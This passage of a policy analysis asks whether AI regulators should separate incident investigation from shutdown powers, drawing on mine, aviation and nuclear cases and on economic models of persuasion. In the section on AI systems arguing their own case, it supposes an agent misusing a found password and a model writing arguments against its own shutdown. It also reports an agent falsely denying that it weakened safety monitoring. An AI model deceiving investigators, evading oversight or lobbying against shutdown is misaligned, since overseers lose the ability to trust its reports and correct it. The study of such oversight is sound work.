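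Gates and colleagues concluded that only suspending the underground rescue could have prevented the second accident. They listed four additional causes but offered no corrective action for three of them because they thought no workable alternative existed. Teaster and Pavlovich were more critical. They found that MSHA had not formally weighed the danger to rescuers against the chance of finding survivors, or gathered all the relevant information about the supports protecting the rescuers. They judged these and other failings together may have affected the outcome. The difference between the reports is consistent with defensive bias, but neither shows that Stricklin influenced the accident investigators' conclusions.

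### Upper Big Branch, 2010

An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners on April 5, 2010. Accident investigators from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) blamed the operator and its parent company, Massey Energy. MSHA also reviewed its own conduct, as its policy requires after an accident that kills three or more people. The reviewers were MSHA employees with no current enforcement duties in the district that had overseen the mine.

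In its internal review, MSHA (2012) said it had found no evidence that district staff or weaknesses in its rules had caused the explosion. It also acknowledged that staff had compromised enforcement by failing to follow agency policy (Borkowski, 2012). The Secretary of Labor had asked the director of NIOSH, which is outside the Labor Department, to appoint four experts to assess the review.

The Independent Panel (2012) accepted that the operator caused the explosion, but judged that the internal review "understates" the role better enforcement could have played in preventing it. The panel asked what would have happened if inspectors had done their jobs properly. Friction from a cutting machine had ignited methane, and the methane explosion had then ignited coal dust throughout the mine. The panel thought inspectors could not have prevented the friction but had missed chances to prevent what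 followed.

Methane had built up because a roof fall restricted airflow. The operator had not installed roof supports that its approved plan required and that would probably have prevented the fall. The missing supports should have been apparent to MSHA inspectors, who visited the passage four times in the months before the explosion. The inspectors also saw excessive coal dust in the mine but did not take appropriate action. The panel concluded that timely enforcement would have reduced the chance of the explosion and might have prevented it.

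MSHA had emphasised that the mine's operator, Massey, concealed violations from inspectors. The panel accepted that concealment would have made enforcement harder, but noted that no operator could hide missing roof supports or dust throughout a mine. The public radio station KAZU (2012) reported that MSHA's head, Joe Main, responded to the panel by repeating the point about Massey's deception and did not address the failures the panel had identified.

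The panel also checked how MSHA's reviewers had gathered their evidence by reading 28 of their 88 interviews with agency employees. It found that interviewers sometimes asked leading questions and tended to "help out" the person answering. But it found no case in which the reviewers had hidden or misrepresented what employees said, and it praised their thorough list of enforcement failures.

The panel attributed much of the problem to how MSHA's reviewers had defined their task. MSHA's policy told them to compare the agency's performance with the law and its own procedures. They interpreted this narrowly, so they could record that an inspector had broken a procedure without asking why, or whether following it would have saved lives. Although MSHA had not written the policy to protect these particular inspectors, it let the reviewers be candid about mistakes without addressing the most damaging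 question about their consequences.

The panel found many of the same failures, including inadequate inspections and weak supervision, in reviews of five earlier disasters. Defensive bias alone cannot explain this repetition, because outsiders had led the critical review of Crandall Canyon. The panel also blamed inexperienced inspectors and a job with too many tasks for anyone to do well. The Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General tested 38 of the internal review's 100 recommendations and reported progress (*MSHA Is Making Progress to Implement the Upper Big Branch Internal Review*, 2013). An agency can therefore act on a review that understates its own responsibility, but it may choose the wrong priorities if it does not know which mistakes mattered most.

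### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

Indonesian investigators led the inquiry into the first MAX crash, with help from the NTSB. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, had to decide whether it could keep flying in the United States.

The first crash, of a Lion Air flight on October 29, 2018, killed 189 people. A flight-control system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. On November 7 the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond if this happened again. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA also began a formal risk assessment, which it completed in December.

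The FAA estimated that the 737 MAX flaw would cause 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it (The Columbian, *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*). The estimate covered 4,800 aircraft (Roll Call, *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2019) over 30 to 40 years. It assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react correctly within ten seconds (AIN, *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*, 2019). The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash, in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killed 157 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

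The estimate implied less short-term risk than the total suggests. Spread evenly over the fleet's lifetime, it amounts to about one crash a year for every 11,000 aircraft in service. Fewer than 400 were flying in early 2019, so the FAA's figures imply a 3 or 4 percent chance of a crash in any one year. Aerospace America reported that the FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, defended the agency by saying it had believed its directive was sufficient, and the low annual risk gives his defence some support. A second crash within five months was strong evidence that the estimate was far too low.

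Defensive bias could have affected the assumption about pilots. The FAA had accepted similar assumptions about quick reactions when it certified the MAX, so anyone who questioned them after the Lion Air crash would also have been questioning the certification. But we can't tell from the estimate why FAA staff made the assumption. They may have been protecting the earlier decision, or they may have sincerely made the same mistake twice.

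Critics were harsher once they knew about the second crash. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Boeing 737 MAX Report* discussed the estimate under the heading "Gambling with the Public's Safety". Hindsight may have influenced that judgment, but the estimate was made before the second crash. It shows that the FAA knew the flaw could cause more accidents, and it records the assumption the agency relied on.

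The public could not challenge that assumption at the time. In May 2019 the FAA told Congress in *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) that "fact-based, data-driven decision making" had guided its response to the crashes. The House committee did not release the risk estimate until December. By then the NTSB had urged the FAA to re-examine its assumptions about pilots' reactions, but it did so six months after the grounding.

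An independent investigator could criticise the FAA's reasoning, but the FAA still had an interest in defending its certification of the aircraft. Removing that interest would have required giving the power to clear aircraft and the power to ground them to separate agencies. A frontier AI regulator that both cleared models and enforced shutdowns would face the same conflict, even if another body investigated every incident.

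### Britain's Health and Safety Executive

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also combines investigation with enforcement. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, its inspectors investigate workplace accidents and can issue a prohibition notice, which stops an activity that risks serious personal injury. The notice can take effect immediately and normally stays in force while an employer appeals to a tribunal. The HSE also prosecutes companies in England and Wales. If combining these powers were enough to cause serious defensive bias, the HSE would be a likely place to find it.

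The HSE's record provides less direct evidence than MSHA's. One reason may be that the HSE has fewer clearances to defend. Most employers do not need its approval before they open a workplace, so an accident may raise questions about a missed inspection but usually not about a formal clearance.

The railways were an exception, because the Railway Inspectorate, which approved new railway equipment, was part of the HSE at the time of the Ladbroke Grove crash in 1999. So when Lord Cullen criticised the inspectorate for trusting the industry too much, he was also criticising a combined body. But he was describing weak regulation before the crash, not a biased investigation afterwards. He recommended a separate rail investigator, which addressed the risk of bias without needing proof that bias had occurred.

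The HSE has also had outside supervision in a major investigation. In December 2005 an explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, injured 43 people. The HSE and the Environment Agency had jointly regulated the depot. Their staff investigated the explosion under a board with an outside chairman, Lord Newton, although officials from both agencies also sat on it. The board's terms of reference required it to examine how the two agencies had regulated the site. The agencies later prosecuted five companies over the explosion.

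Buncefield is therefore little evidence of how the HSE would investigate itself without outside oversight. Most HSE investigations have no outside board, so an absence of documented bias in them is only weak reassurance. The differences between MSHA's accounts and those of outsiders came to light largely because senators and Labor Secretaries asked for outside reviews.

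## Can a regulator be argued out of a shutdown it was ready to order?

Yes, and the clearest documented case is the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In November 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US nuclear plants, drafted an order to shut the reactor down by the end of the year. The operator argued for more time and offered some precautions, and the NRC dropped the order about a week after sending it to its commissioners. The reactor ran until mid-February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the cooling water.

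The case doesn't clearly support the separated model, even though the NRC is a combined body. The operator had misled the NRC about the state of the lid, and a separate agency relying on the same documents could have made the same mistake. Companies can also persuade investigators who have no power to order a shutdown.

### Four channels of persuasion

A company that wants to keep operating usually owns the site, keeps the records and takes the photographs, so it can choose what evidence officials see. Selective evidence can sway even a perfectly rational official, an effect economists study as Bayesian persuasion.

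Repeated contact also helps the company. At each meeting, its staff can learn which objections remain and prepare answers for the next one. The officials get to know the staff and may come to trust them.

A company can concentrate its arguments against a shutdown on the probability of an accident, because nobody can observe that probability, whereas everyone can check what the shutdown would cost. Suppose a shutdown would cost $50 million and an accident would cost $10 billion. The shutdown is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than 0.5 percentage points, so the company can accept the $50 million figure and still argue that the reduction in risk is too small.

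Finally, the company can ask for a delay. A few more weeks of operation add only a little risk, and officials may struggle to explain why their deadline is better than a slightly later one.

None of this is improper in itself. Operators know their plants better than anyone else, and regulators should hear what a shutdown would cost.

### How the NRC dropped its order

The lid of the Davis-Besse reactor was a dome of carbon steel about six inches thick, lined with stainless steel. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles passed through it and guided the control rods, which slow or stop the nuclear reaction. The cooling water contained boric acid, which corrodes carbon steel. A crack along a nozzle's length can let this water leak out. A crack around the circumference is more dangerous, because the pressure inside could blow the nozzle out of the lid. The cooling water would then escape, and the core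 could melt if the backup systems failed.

In early 2001 the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found circumferential cracks in several nozzles. In August the NRC issued a bulletin asking the operators of the twelve most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31, or to explain why they could safely wait. The inspections required a shutdown. The deadline was not a legal requirement, as an NRC official later stressed in Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002).

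By mid-November Davis-Besse was the only one of the twelve without an agreed date. Its operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop at the end of March 2002. NRC staff had good reason to expect cracks, because the six other reactors from the same manufacturer all had them, and three had circumferential ones. FirstEnergy's own analysis suggested that between one and nine nozzles were leaking. The plant's licence conditions allowed no leakage from the nozzles and required a complete shutdown within 30 hours if anyone found a leak.

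The NRC's Inspector General reconstructed the decision in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002). The draft order, written for the NRC's director of reactor regulation to sign, stated that "a potentially hazardous condition exists". Engineers, enforcement staff and lawyers reviewed the draft, and on November 21 the NRC's top staff official sent it to the commissioners.

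About six days later, a senior NRC manager, on the director's instructions, called FirstEnergy's president, told him about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the NRC not to issue it. FirstEnergy sent a list that afternoon.

The company offered to shut down by February 16, six weeks earlier than it had planned, and to inspect every nozzle during the shutdown. Until then, it would run its cooling water at 598°F instead of 605°F, keep more backup equipment available, and assign an operator to respond to an accident. It said it could not start refuelling sooner because it could not get the fuel.

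On November 28, between 12 and 16 NRC staff met to discuss the offer and voted twice. In the first vote, three people chose to issue the order rather than accept the offer. The manager running the meeting then asked whether the staff thought a nozzle ejection or other serious event was likely before February 16. Everyone agreed it was not.

The second question set a much lower standard for letting the plant run. The NRC can act when it lacks "reasonable assurance" that a plant is safe, and an engineer can lack that assurance without expecting an accident in the next few weeks. The director spoke to the three dissenters the next day. They told him they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection, and he dropped the order.

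### Why the NRC gave way

NRC staff struggled to rebut the appeal for delay because they had picked December 31 to give operators five months to arrange inspections, not because the danger rose on that date. When the commissioners' assistants asked why January 5 would be worse, the staff had no good answer. The Inspector General concluded that defending the date had distracted the staff from their original finding that the plant might not be safe without an inspection.

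Cost mattered too, although investigators and the NRC disagreed about how much. FirstEnergy's president had told the director that an early shutdown would have a significant impact. One senior NRC manager wrote in an email that it would be "clearly punitive" to close plants immediately and leave them idle while they waited for inspection equipment. The Inspector General found that the NRC had delayed the shutdown largely to spare FirstEnergy expense.

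The commissioners unanimously rejected that finding. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003), their chairman, Meserve, replied that the NRC considered costs only after it was satisfied about safety, and pointed to the unanimous second vote. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the dispute in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) and found nothing in the NRC's records that settled it.

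Many NRC staff also told the Inspector General that they were unwilling to act without absolute proof of a violation. GAO called this a Catch-22, since the NRC could not prove that a nozzle was leaking unless the plant shut down for an inspection. Meserve denied that the NRC had required absolute proof. But the NRC had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once in its 28-year history, in 1987, after finding control-room staff asleep. Still, most of the twelve operators inspected on time without an order, perhaps partly because they knew the NRC could issue one.

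The risk calculation should have made the NRC more cautious. Its staff estimated a 1-in-50 chance per year that a nozzle would fail and cause a loss of coolant. FirstEnergy put the chance that such an accident would damage the core at 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives a core damage risk of about 1 in 18,500 per year. Under the guidance the NRC was using, it would not normally approve a change that added more than 1 in 100,000 per year to that risk.

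NRC officials told GAO that the risk was acceptable because it would last only seven weeks, and they estimated the chance of core damage in that time at about 1 in 200,000. GAO found that this was ten times the level suggested in the NRC's guidance on relaxing operating requirements. GAO's consultants said the estimate was too low because it ignored corrosion, and that it was probably too uncertain to be of much use.

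The precautions may have done little to reduce the risk. One NRC official described them to GAO as "window dressing", because a seven-degree drop in temperature would barely slow a crack over seven weeks. Staff put more weight on the operator who would respond to an accident, but later learned that FirstEnergy had intended this person to do other jobs as well. Meserve maintained that the misunderstanding had not affected the risk assessment, but accepted that the NRC should have recorded its reasons earlier. It did not do so until December 2002, a year after the decision.

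The director may never have been ready to issue the order. He told the Inspector General that he had thought he lacked the legal grounds and had sent the draft only to put the commissioners on notice. But no one else the Inspector General interviewed had voiced that doubt, and Meserve wrote that the NRC would certainly have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date. FirstEnergy's president said he had promised to close the plant voluntarily if NRC staff remained unconvinced, so the NRC might have obtained the shutdown with a phone call.

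### What FirstEnergy left out

When the plant closed in February 2002, the cracks were no worse than NRC staff had predicted, as Meserve said. Only one was circumferential, and it did not go all the way through the nozzle wall. But in March workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid. Boric acid from a leaking nozzle had corroded through about six inches of steel, and the remaining lining, which was not designed to hold pressure, had begun to bulge and crack.

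The NRC preliminarily estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months. The extension used up some of a small margin, though it did not cause the damage, which had been developing for years. Repairs and other work kept the plant closed for two years. Together with the shutdown itself, they cost about $640 million.

FirstEnergy's argument for waiting had depended on its inspections in 1996, 1998 and 2000. It told the NRC that it had viewed 65 of the 69 nozzles in 1996 and found no leaks. It calculated that a crack starting just after that inspection would take seven and a half years to become dangerous, and concluded that the reactor could safely run until spring 2002. If the 1996 inspection had missed leaking nozzles, the calculation would be invalid.

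The inspections had been much less thorough than FirstEnergy claimed. *United States v. Geisen* (2010), a federal appeals court decision, describes the trial testimony of a government expert who had studied the inspection videos. The expert testified that only 51 nozzles were visible in 1996, 28 of them clearly enough for the kind of examination the NRC wanted. FirstEnergy had reported viewing 45 nozzles in 2000, but the expert counted 23, of which 5 met the NRC's standard.

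David Geisen, a FirstEnergy engineering manager, showed NRC staff parts of the videos on November 8, 2001. Allen Hiser, an NRC engineer, testified that Geisen held the remote control, jumped between sections, and left out footage of large acid deposits. According to Hiser, Geisen also said the 2000 tape was even worse, so he wouldn't bother to show it. Geisen testified that he had played the whole 1996 tape. Hiser said he did not know whether the omissions were deliberate, but the remark about the 2000 tape should have prompted the NRC to ask for all of it. When Hiser watched the tapes in 2002, he saw far more acid than he had expected.

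A jury convicted Geisen of concealing facts from the NRC and making false statements, and acquitted a contractor tried alongside him. The trial judge called it a close case. Geisen received four months of home confinement and three years of probation, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). The appeals court upheld his conviction.

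FirstEnergy avoided a trial by agreeing in January 2006 to pay $28 million. The company admitted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC to keep the plant open, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). It had already paid a $5.45 million civil penalty, as the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) reported.

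### Would a separate investigator have changed the outcome?

A separate investigator would probably not have changed the decision in November 2001. Davis-Besse had not had an accident, so a body like the NTSB might have had nothing to investigate. Even if it had opened an inquiry after the Oconee cracks, the NRC would still have held the power to shut down Davis-Besse, and FirstEnergy would still have been negotiating with the NRC. An outside investigator could have helped mainly by obtaining the complete videos and warning the NRC about them, though the NRC could have asked for the videos itself.

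An independent investigator might have been more useful in the years before the decision. GAO found that NRC inspectors at the plant had known about acid deposits on the lid and air monitors clogged with acid, but had not recognised what they meant. The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a good performer, which led to fewer inspections. In 1999 it had closed the office that analysed operating experience across the industry. French plants had already reported corrosion from leaking coolant, and a team whose only job was to look for causes might have connected those reports with the signs at Davis-Besse.

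The NRC later acknowledged an "institutional failure" in its oversight of the plant's April 2000 refuelling stop, according to *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004).

Outside scrutiny had more effect after the damage came to light. The NRC's own investigators developed the criminal case against FirstEnergy's staff, so the combined body could expose the company's deception. But the sharpest criticism of the NRC's decision came from the Inspector General and GAO, neither of which answered to the officials who had made it. Public interest groups also asked for an independent review of the damaged reactor, citing a 1996 order to the Millstone plant as a precedent, according to NRC records. The NRC refused because the review would duplicate its own work, according to its *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Damage* (2002).

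A better procedure might have helped more than a separate agency. The NRC could have required someone outside the negotiations to examine the original evidence, and required the director to write down his reasons before dropping the order. GAO recommended specific guidance for shutdown decisions, including how to weigh different kinds of evidence. The NRC replied that it already had enough guidance.

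### Persuading investigators who cannot enforce

The NTSB relies on the companies it investigates for technical help. Under its party system, it invites organisations such as the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union to join the fact-finding. Their engineers work in teams led by NTSB investigators, see evidence as it emerges, and can propose conclusions at the end. The NTSB bars lawyers and insurers from representing a party, and its own staff and board do the final analysis. Even so, a manufacturer has months of contact with the investigators and often knows more about the aircraft than they do.

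In *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a RAND study of this system, Cynthia Lebow and colleagues warned that the companies best placed to help an investigation are also likely to be defendants in the lawsuits that follow, which gives them a reason to steer attention away from their own mistakes. RAND did not recommend abolishing the system, because the NTSB needed their expertise. It advised the board to make more use of independent specialists, such as those at universities and government laboratories.

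The investigation of TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in 1996, showed how a party can fail to hand over evidence without meaning to. Investigators focused on vapour in the centre fuel tank. In 1980 Boeing studied overheating in the same tank on a military version of the aircraft, but it did not give that study to the NTSB until 1999. Boeing said the omission was unintentional.

The NTSB clashed with Boeing again after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024. Two months later the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that Boeing had still not supplied records of the work on the panel or the names of everyone on the team that did it. Boeing then provided the names and said it could find no record of the work. In June a Boeing executive gave reporters unpublished details of the investigation and discussed possible causes. The NTSB objected that Boeing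 had broken the rules for parties to an investigation and had portrayed its work as a search for the individual responsible.

The NTSB responded by cutting off Boeing's access to the information the investigation produced, though it let Boeing remain a party. It also barred Boeing from questioning other participants at a public hearing and told the Justice Department what had happened. An investigator without enforcement powers can still penalise a company by withdrawing a privilege. The threat is limited because doing so may also deprive the NTSB of help it needs.

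Officials can come to share an industry's outlook even when nobody misleads them, a tendency often called regulatory capture. Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite studied it among Australian nursing-home inspectors in *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992). They found three separate attitudes where other writers had assumed one: identifying with the industry, sympathising with its difficulties in meeting standards, and lacking toughness. They found only weak support for the popular theory that officials are captured because they move between industry and government. Nursing-home inspectors do very different work from crash investigators or AI engineers, but the results suggest that banning hires from industry would not be enough to prevent persuasion. Such a ban would also deprive an AI agency of many of the people who understand the systems.

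### When an AI system can argue its own case

An AI system under investigation after an incident may be able to answer questions or write arguments against its own shutdown. In the water-utility case, investigators might ask the agent why it used the password it found, and the developer might use the same model to draft objections to a shutdown order. The model's answers could mislead even if it had no wish to survive, since it might produce a plausible but false explanation. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had falsely denied weakening the company's safety monitoring.

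In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims, but the techniques that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Officials could face a similar problem if a developer sent them hundreds of pages of technical argument that they had no time to check.

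*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, reports an experiment closer to the problem of judging evidence. In it, 1,242 people took a quiz. Some worked alone, some chatted with a human who could earn a bonus for persuading them, and others chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the persuader argued for wrong answers, the model lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points compared with people who worked alone, while humans lowered it by about 8. When the persuader argued for correct answers, the model raised accuracy by about 12 points and humans by about 8. Investigators could therefore lose useful help if they refused to question a model at all.

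Neither experiment shows how expert officials would behave. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, and they could not inspect logs, consult colleagues or take weeks to decide. Officials with those advantages might be much harder to mislead. But they would face repeated arguments from a well-funded company, and the models in these experiments were weaker than those available in late 2026.

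Some evidence suggests that expertise offers only partial protection against bad AI advice. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, to diagnose medical cases with advice from a language model. Those shown advice with deliberate errors scored about 73 percent, while those shown advice without them scored about 85 percent. The study was small, and it tested whether doctors would accept bad advice, not whether they could resist a sustained argument. Still, its results suggest that investigators should check an AI system's account of an incident against logs that neither the system nor its developer could have altered.

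## What do formal models predict when one body holds both powers?

Formal models predict that a body with both powers will be slow to stop a system it has cleared and easier for the system's developer to persuade. Once the body has ordered a stop, it becomes harder to persuade because it wants to defend that decision. Splitting the powers makes secret deals between officials and companies more difficult, but an enforcer that granted the original clearance may still disregard an independent investigator's findings.

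Economists developed the models below to study banks, regulated companies, government ministries and courts. The models' predictions follow from their assumptions, so they can't show how often real officials behave as predicted.

### Closing a failing bank too late

In *Self-Interested Bank Regulation* (1993), Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor modelled a regulator that cares about its reputation. The government insures every deposit, so depositors have no reason to watch what the bank does. The owners keep the profit if a risky investment pays off, but the insurer bears much of the loss if it fails. The regulator can check the bank's first investment and demand a safer one. Later it decides how far the bank's capital must fall before it closes the bank.

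The public would want a bank closed once its capital is so low that its owners would choose a gamble that loses money on average. But the regulator also wants outsiders to believe that it monitors banks well. They cannot observe its skill directly, and a closure suggests that it missed a bad investment earlier. In simplified form, if B is the public's gain from a closure and R is the damage to the regulator's reputation, the regulator closes a bank only when B is greater than R. It leaves a bank open when B is positive but no greater than R, even though the public would want it closed. Bankers who expect this leniency take more risk from the start.

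In this model, the regulator has a motive to delay closing a bank because it monitored that bank, so an AI agency could have the same motive even if it had never formally cleared a system. The motive would be weaker if an independent investigator were going to publish an account of the agency's monitoring anyway, because a shutdown would then reveal little new. Delay is not always bad for the public, since closing one bank could lead depositors to doubt others that the same regulator had approved and withdraw money from sound ones.

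### Making collusion harder

Collusion here means a secret deal in which an official hides evidence in return for a benefit, such as money or a promised job. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, found that dividing tasks and information among several self-interested regulators can reduce the threat of collusion. In their model, the company has information about itself that the government lacks. Each regulator learns part of this information and can offer to hide it in return for a bribe, so the government has to offer a larger reward for honest reporting.

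A simplified example shows why dividing the information helps. Suppose hiding a damaging document is worth 8 to the company if nobody else has evidence against it, but only 3 if another regulator does. A single regulator holding all the evidence knows when it can demand a bribe of 8, so the government must pay it 8 to stay honest. A regulator that sees only its own document doesn't know whether other evidence exists. If it wants to be sure the company will accept, it can ask for only 3, so a reward of 3 will keep it honest.

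Laffont and Martimort's result depends on regulators making offers of that kind. In the illustration, a regulator willing to risk a refusal would still ask for 8 if it thought there was more than a three-in-eight chance that nobody else had evidence.

Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, built a model closer to accident investigation. One official checks a company's precautions before any accident, and an investigator may examine them afterwards. The company can bribe the first official to overlook poor precautions. If one body does both jobs, the company can pay it the same modest bribe whatever happens later. A separate investigator might uncover the bribe after an accident, so the company can pay only in the remaining cases and has to offer more each time. Larger bribes are harder to hide, so the official receives less of each dollar the company pays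 when the investigator is separate.

Suppose the official's silence is worth 4 to the company, and a bribe of b gives the official a benefit of b − 0.05b². In a combined body, the official would take a bribe of 4 every time, for a benefit of 4 − 0.8 = 3.2. If a separate investigator would uncover the bribe one time in five, the company could pay 5 the other four times. The company's average cost is still 4, but the official's average benefit falls to 0.8 × (5 − 1.25) = 3.0. The government can then keep the official honest with a reward of 3.0 instead of 3.2.

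The gain from having two bodies disappears if large bribes are as easy to hide as small ones. Hiriart and colleagues also found no difference between one body and two when officials are honest. FirstEnergy influenced the NRC through argument and misleading evidence, so a model of bribery explains little about Davis-Besse. The model fits better where officials hope for jobs with the companies they oversee.

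Separation also has drawbacks in these models. Hiriart and colleagues expected it to lead to more inspections and investigations, and so to larger budgets. In *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, Martimort (1999) found that having two regulators instead of one reduces a company's profit from its private information, but also makes the regulated activity less efficient.

### Opposed advocates and a neutral inquirer

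*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) compares a single neutral inquirer with two advocates who each look for evidence on one side. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) sketched the argument earlier, and *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) later restated and extended the model.

Suppose that after the water-utility break-in, an agency has temporarily cut off the AI system's network tools. It then withdraws the system entirely if it finds only evidence of danger, restores the tools if it finds only evidence of safety, and changes nothing if it finds both or neither. Looking for each kind of evidence takes effort K and succeeds with probability x. The government cannot write a contract that rewards good evidence, so it has to base the agency's pay on the final decision.

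A single inquirer then has little reason to search on both sides, because a second discovery cancels the first and the inquirer appears to have done nothing. Searching on one side changes the decision with probability x, and searching on both changes it with probability 2x(1 − x). The second search therefore raises the probability by only x(1 − 2x), so it is worthwhile only if the reward for a changed decision is at least K/[x(1 − 2x)]. If x is one half or more, no reward is large enough.

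Using two advocates avoids the problem. The government pays one only if the agency withdraws the system and the other only if the agency restores the tools. Each wins when it finds evidence and its opponent does not, which happens with probability x(1 − x), so a reward of K/[x(1 − x)] just covers its effort on average. If K is 1 and x is 0.4, the two advocates together cost the government 2 on average, compared with 6 for the single inquirer to produce the same evidence.

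This argument supports dividing up the work, but it doesn't support having a neutral investigator like the NTSB. The NTSB partly avoids the problem because people can judge its published reports directly, whether or not the FAA grounds an aircraft. Tirole acknowledged that officials can build careers on the quality of their arguments and that he was overstating the role of rewards tied to decisions. The problem could be worse in a combined body if managers credited investigators mainly for the shutdown orders that followed their work.

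Beniers and colleagues assumed that advocates cannot forge or hide evidence. A developer that controls the logs can hide them, so an advocate for stopping its system would need legal access to the originals. When two advocates search at once, an early discovery by one can discourage the other from continuing, and the government has to pay them more to prevent this. Beniers and colleagues found that making the advocates take turns removes the extra cost in some cases, but leads to a slower decision or less evidence.

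Tirole also gave a reason for separation that does not depend on bias. Once a government has paid for half of a project, it may sensibly decide to finish it even if the first half went badly over budget. Managers who expect this have less reason to control costs. The government can restore their incentive by handing control to a tougher ministry after an overrun. By the same logic, a developer might take more care before an incident if it knew that a stricter agency would take charge of its system afterward.

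### Persuading a rational judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) shows that someone can sway a perfectly rational judge by choosing which test to run, without lying. In the example, a prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but must report the full results, and the judge knows how the investigation was designed.

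Without evidence, the judge would acquit everyone. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30 percent of cases. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. A judge who sees an incriminating result knows the chance of guilt is 50 percent and convicts, so the conviction rate rises to 60 percent.

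An AI developer could use the same method by choosing how hard to test its system. If it spends only an afternoon trying to provoke a break-out, every safe system will pass, and so will many dangerous ones. Even if the enforcer knows the test was easy, it may still conclude from a pass that the system is less likely to be dangerous.

Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that no other way of communicating with a rational judge would give the prosecutor a larger gain, even though the prosecutor in this model cannot hide results that favor the company being judged. Their figures are therefore an upper limit on that gain, unless the judge believes false statements.

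### A worked example

The following illustration combines defensive bias with persuasion, using invented losses and probabilities. An enforcer has to decide whether a system may run. Stopping a safe system and letting a dangerous one continue each cause the public a loss of 10. If p is the probability that the system is dangerous, the expected loss is 10p from letting it run and 10(1 − p) from stopping it. An unbiased enforcer stops the system when 10p > 10(1 − p), or p > 0.5. This threshold is the enforcer's bar.

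Suppose the enforcer cleared the system itself and would suffer embarrassment worth 5 if it reversed the clearance. It stops the system only when 10p is greater than 10(1 − p) + 5, so its threshold for p rises to 0.75. If it has instead already stopped the system, lifting the stop would cause the same embarrassment. It then lifts the stop only when 10p + 5 is less than 10(1 − p), which requires p to be below 0.25.

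Suppose next that 90 of every 100 systems in this position are dangerous, so p starts at 0.9, and the developer designs the test. Its best test passes all 10 safe systems and as many dangerous ones as the enforcer will tolerate. Let t be the enforcer's bar, the highest probability of danger it will accept in a system that passes. Under the best test, systems that pass are dangerous with probability t, and all systems that fail are dangerous. If q is the share of systems that pass, then qt + (1 − q) = 0.9, because the average across both groups must equal the original probability. This gives q = 0.1/(1 − t).

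The value of q is 0.1/0.5, or 20 percent, for the unbiased enforcer; 0.1/0.25, or 40 percent, for the one defending a clearance; and 0.1/0.75, or about 13 percent, for the one defending a stop. With full evidence, only the 10 safe systems run, regardless of the enforcer's threshold.

| Enforcer | Bar | Safe systems running | Dangerous systems running | Share running | Cost to the public per 100 systems |
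|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 20% | 100 |
| Defending a clearance | 0.75 | 10 | 30 | 40% | 300 |
| Defending a stop | 0.25 | 10 | about 3 | about 13% | about 33 |
| Any of these, with full evidence | – | 10 | 0 | 10% | 0 |

An enforcer defending its earlier clearance is easier for the developer to persuade, because the developer has less doubt to remove, while an enforcer defending a stop is harder to persuade. This pattern does not depend on these particular numbers. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that a persuader never does worse when the judge's preferences move closer to its own, as the enforcer's do when it wants to vindicate its clearance.

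The last column shows that the public bears the loss from the enforcer's bias. Stopping all 100 systems without any test would cause a public loss of 100, because 10 of them are safe. An unbiased enforcer that accepts the developer's test causes the same loss, and an enforcer defending its clearance causes three times as much.

If p starts at 0.7 instead, the enforcer defending its clearance lets the system run without asking for evidence, because 0.7 is below its threshold. An unbiased enforcer would demand a test, and the developer could get 60 percent of systems through. So an outsider might find no sign of persuasion at a badly biased agency because the developer never needed to argue.

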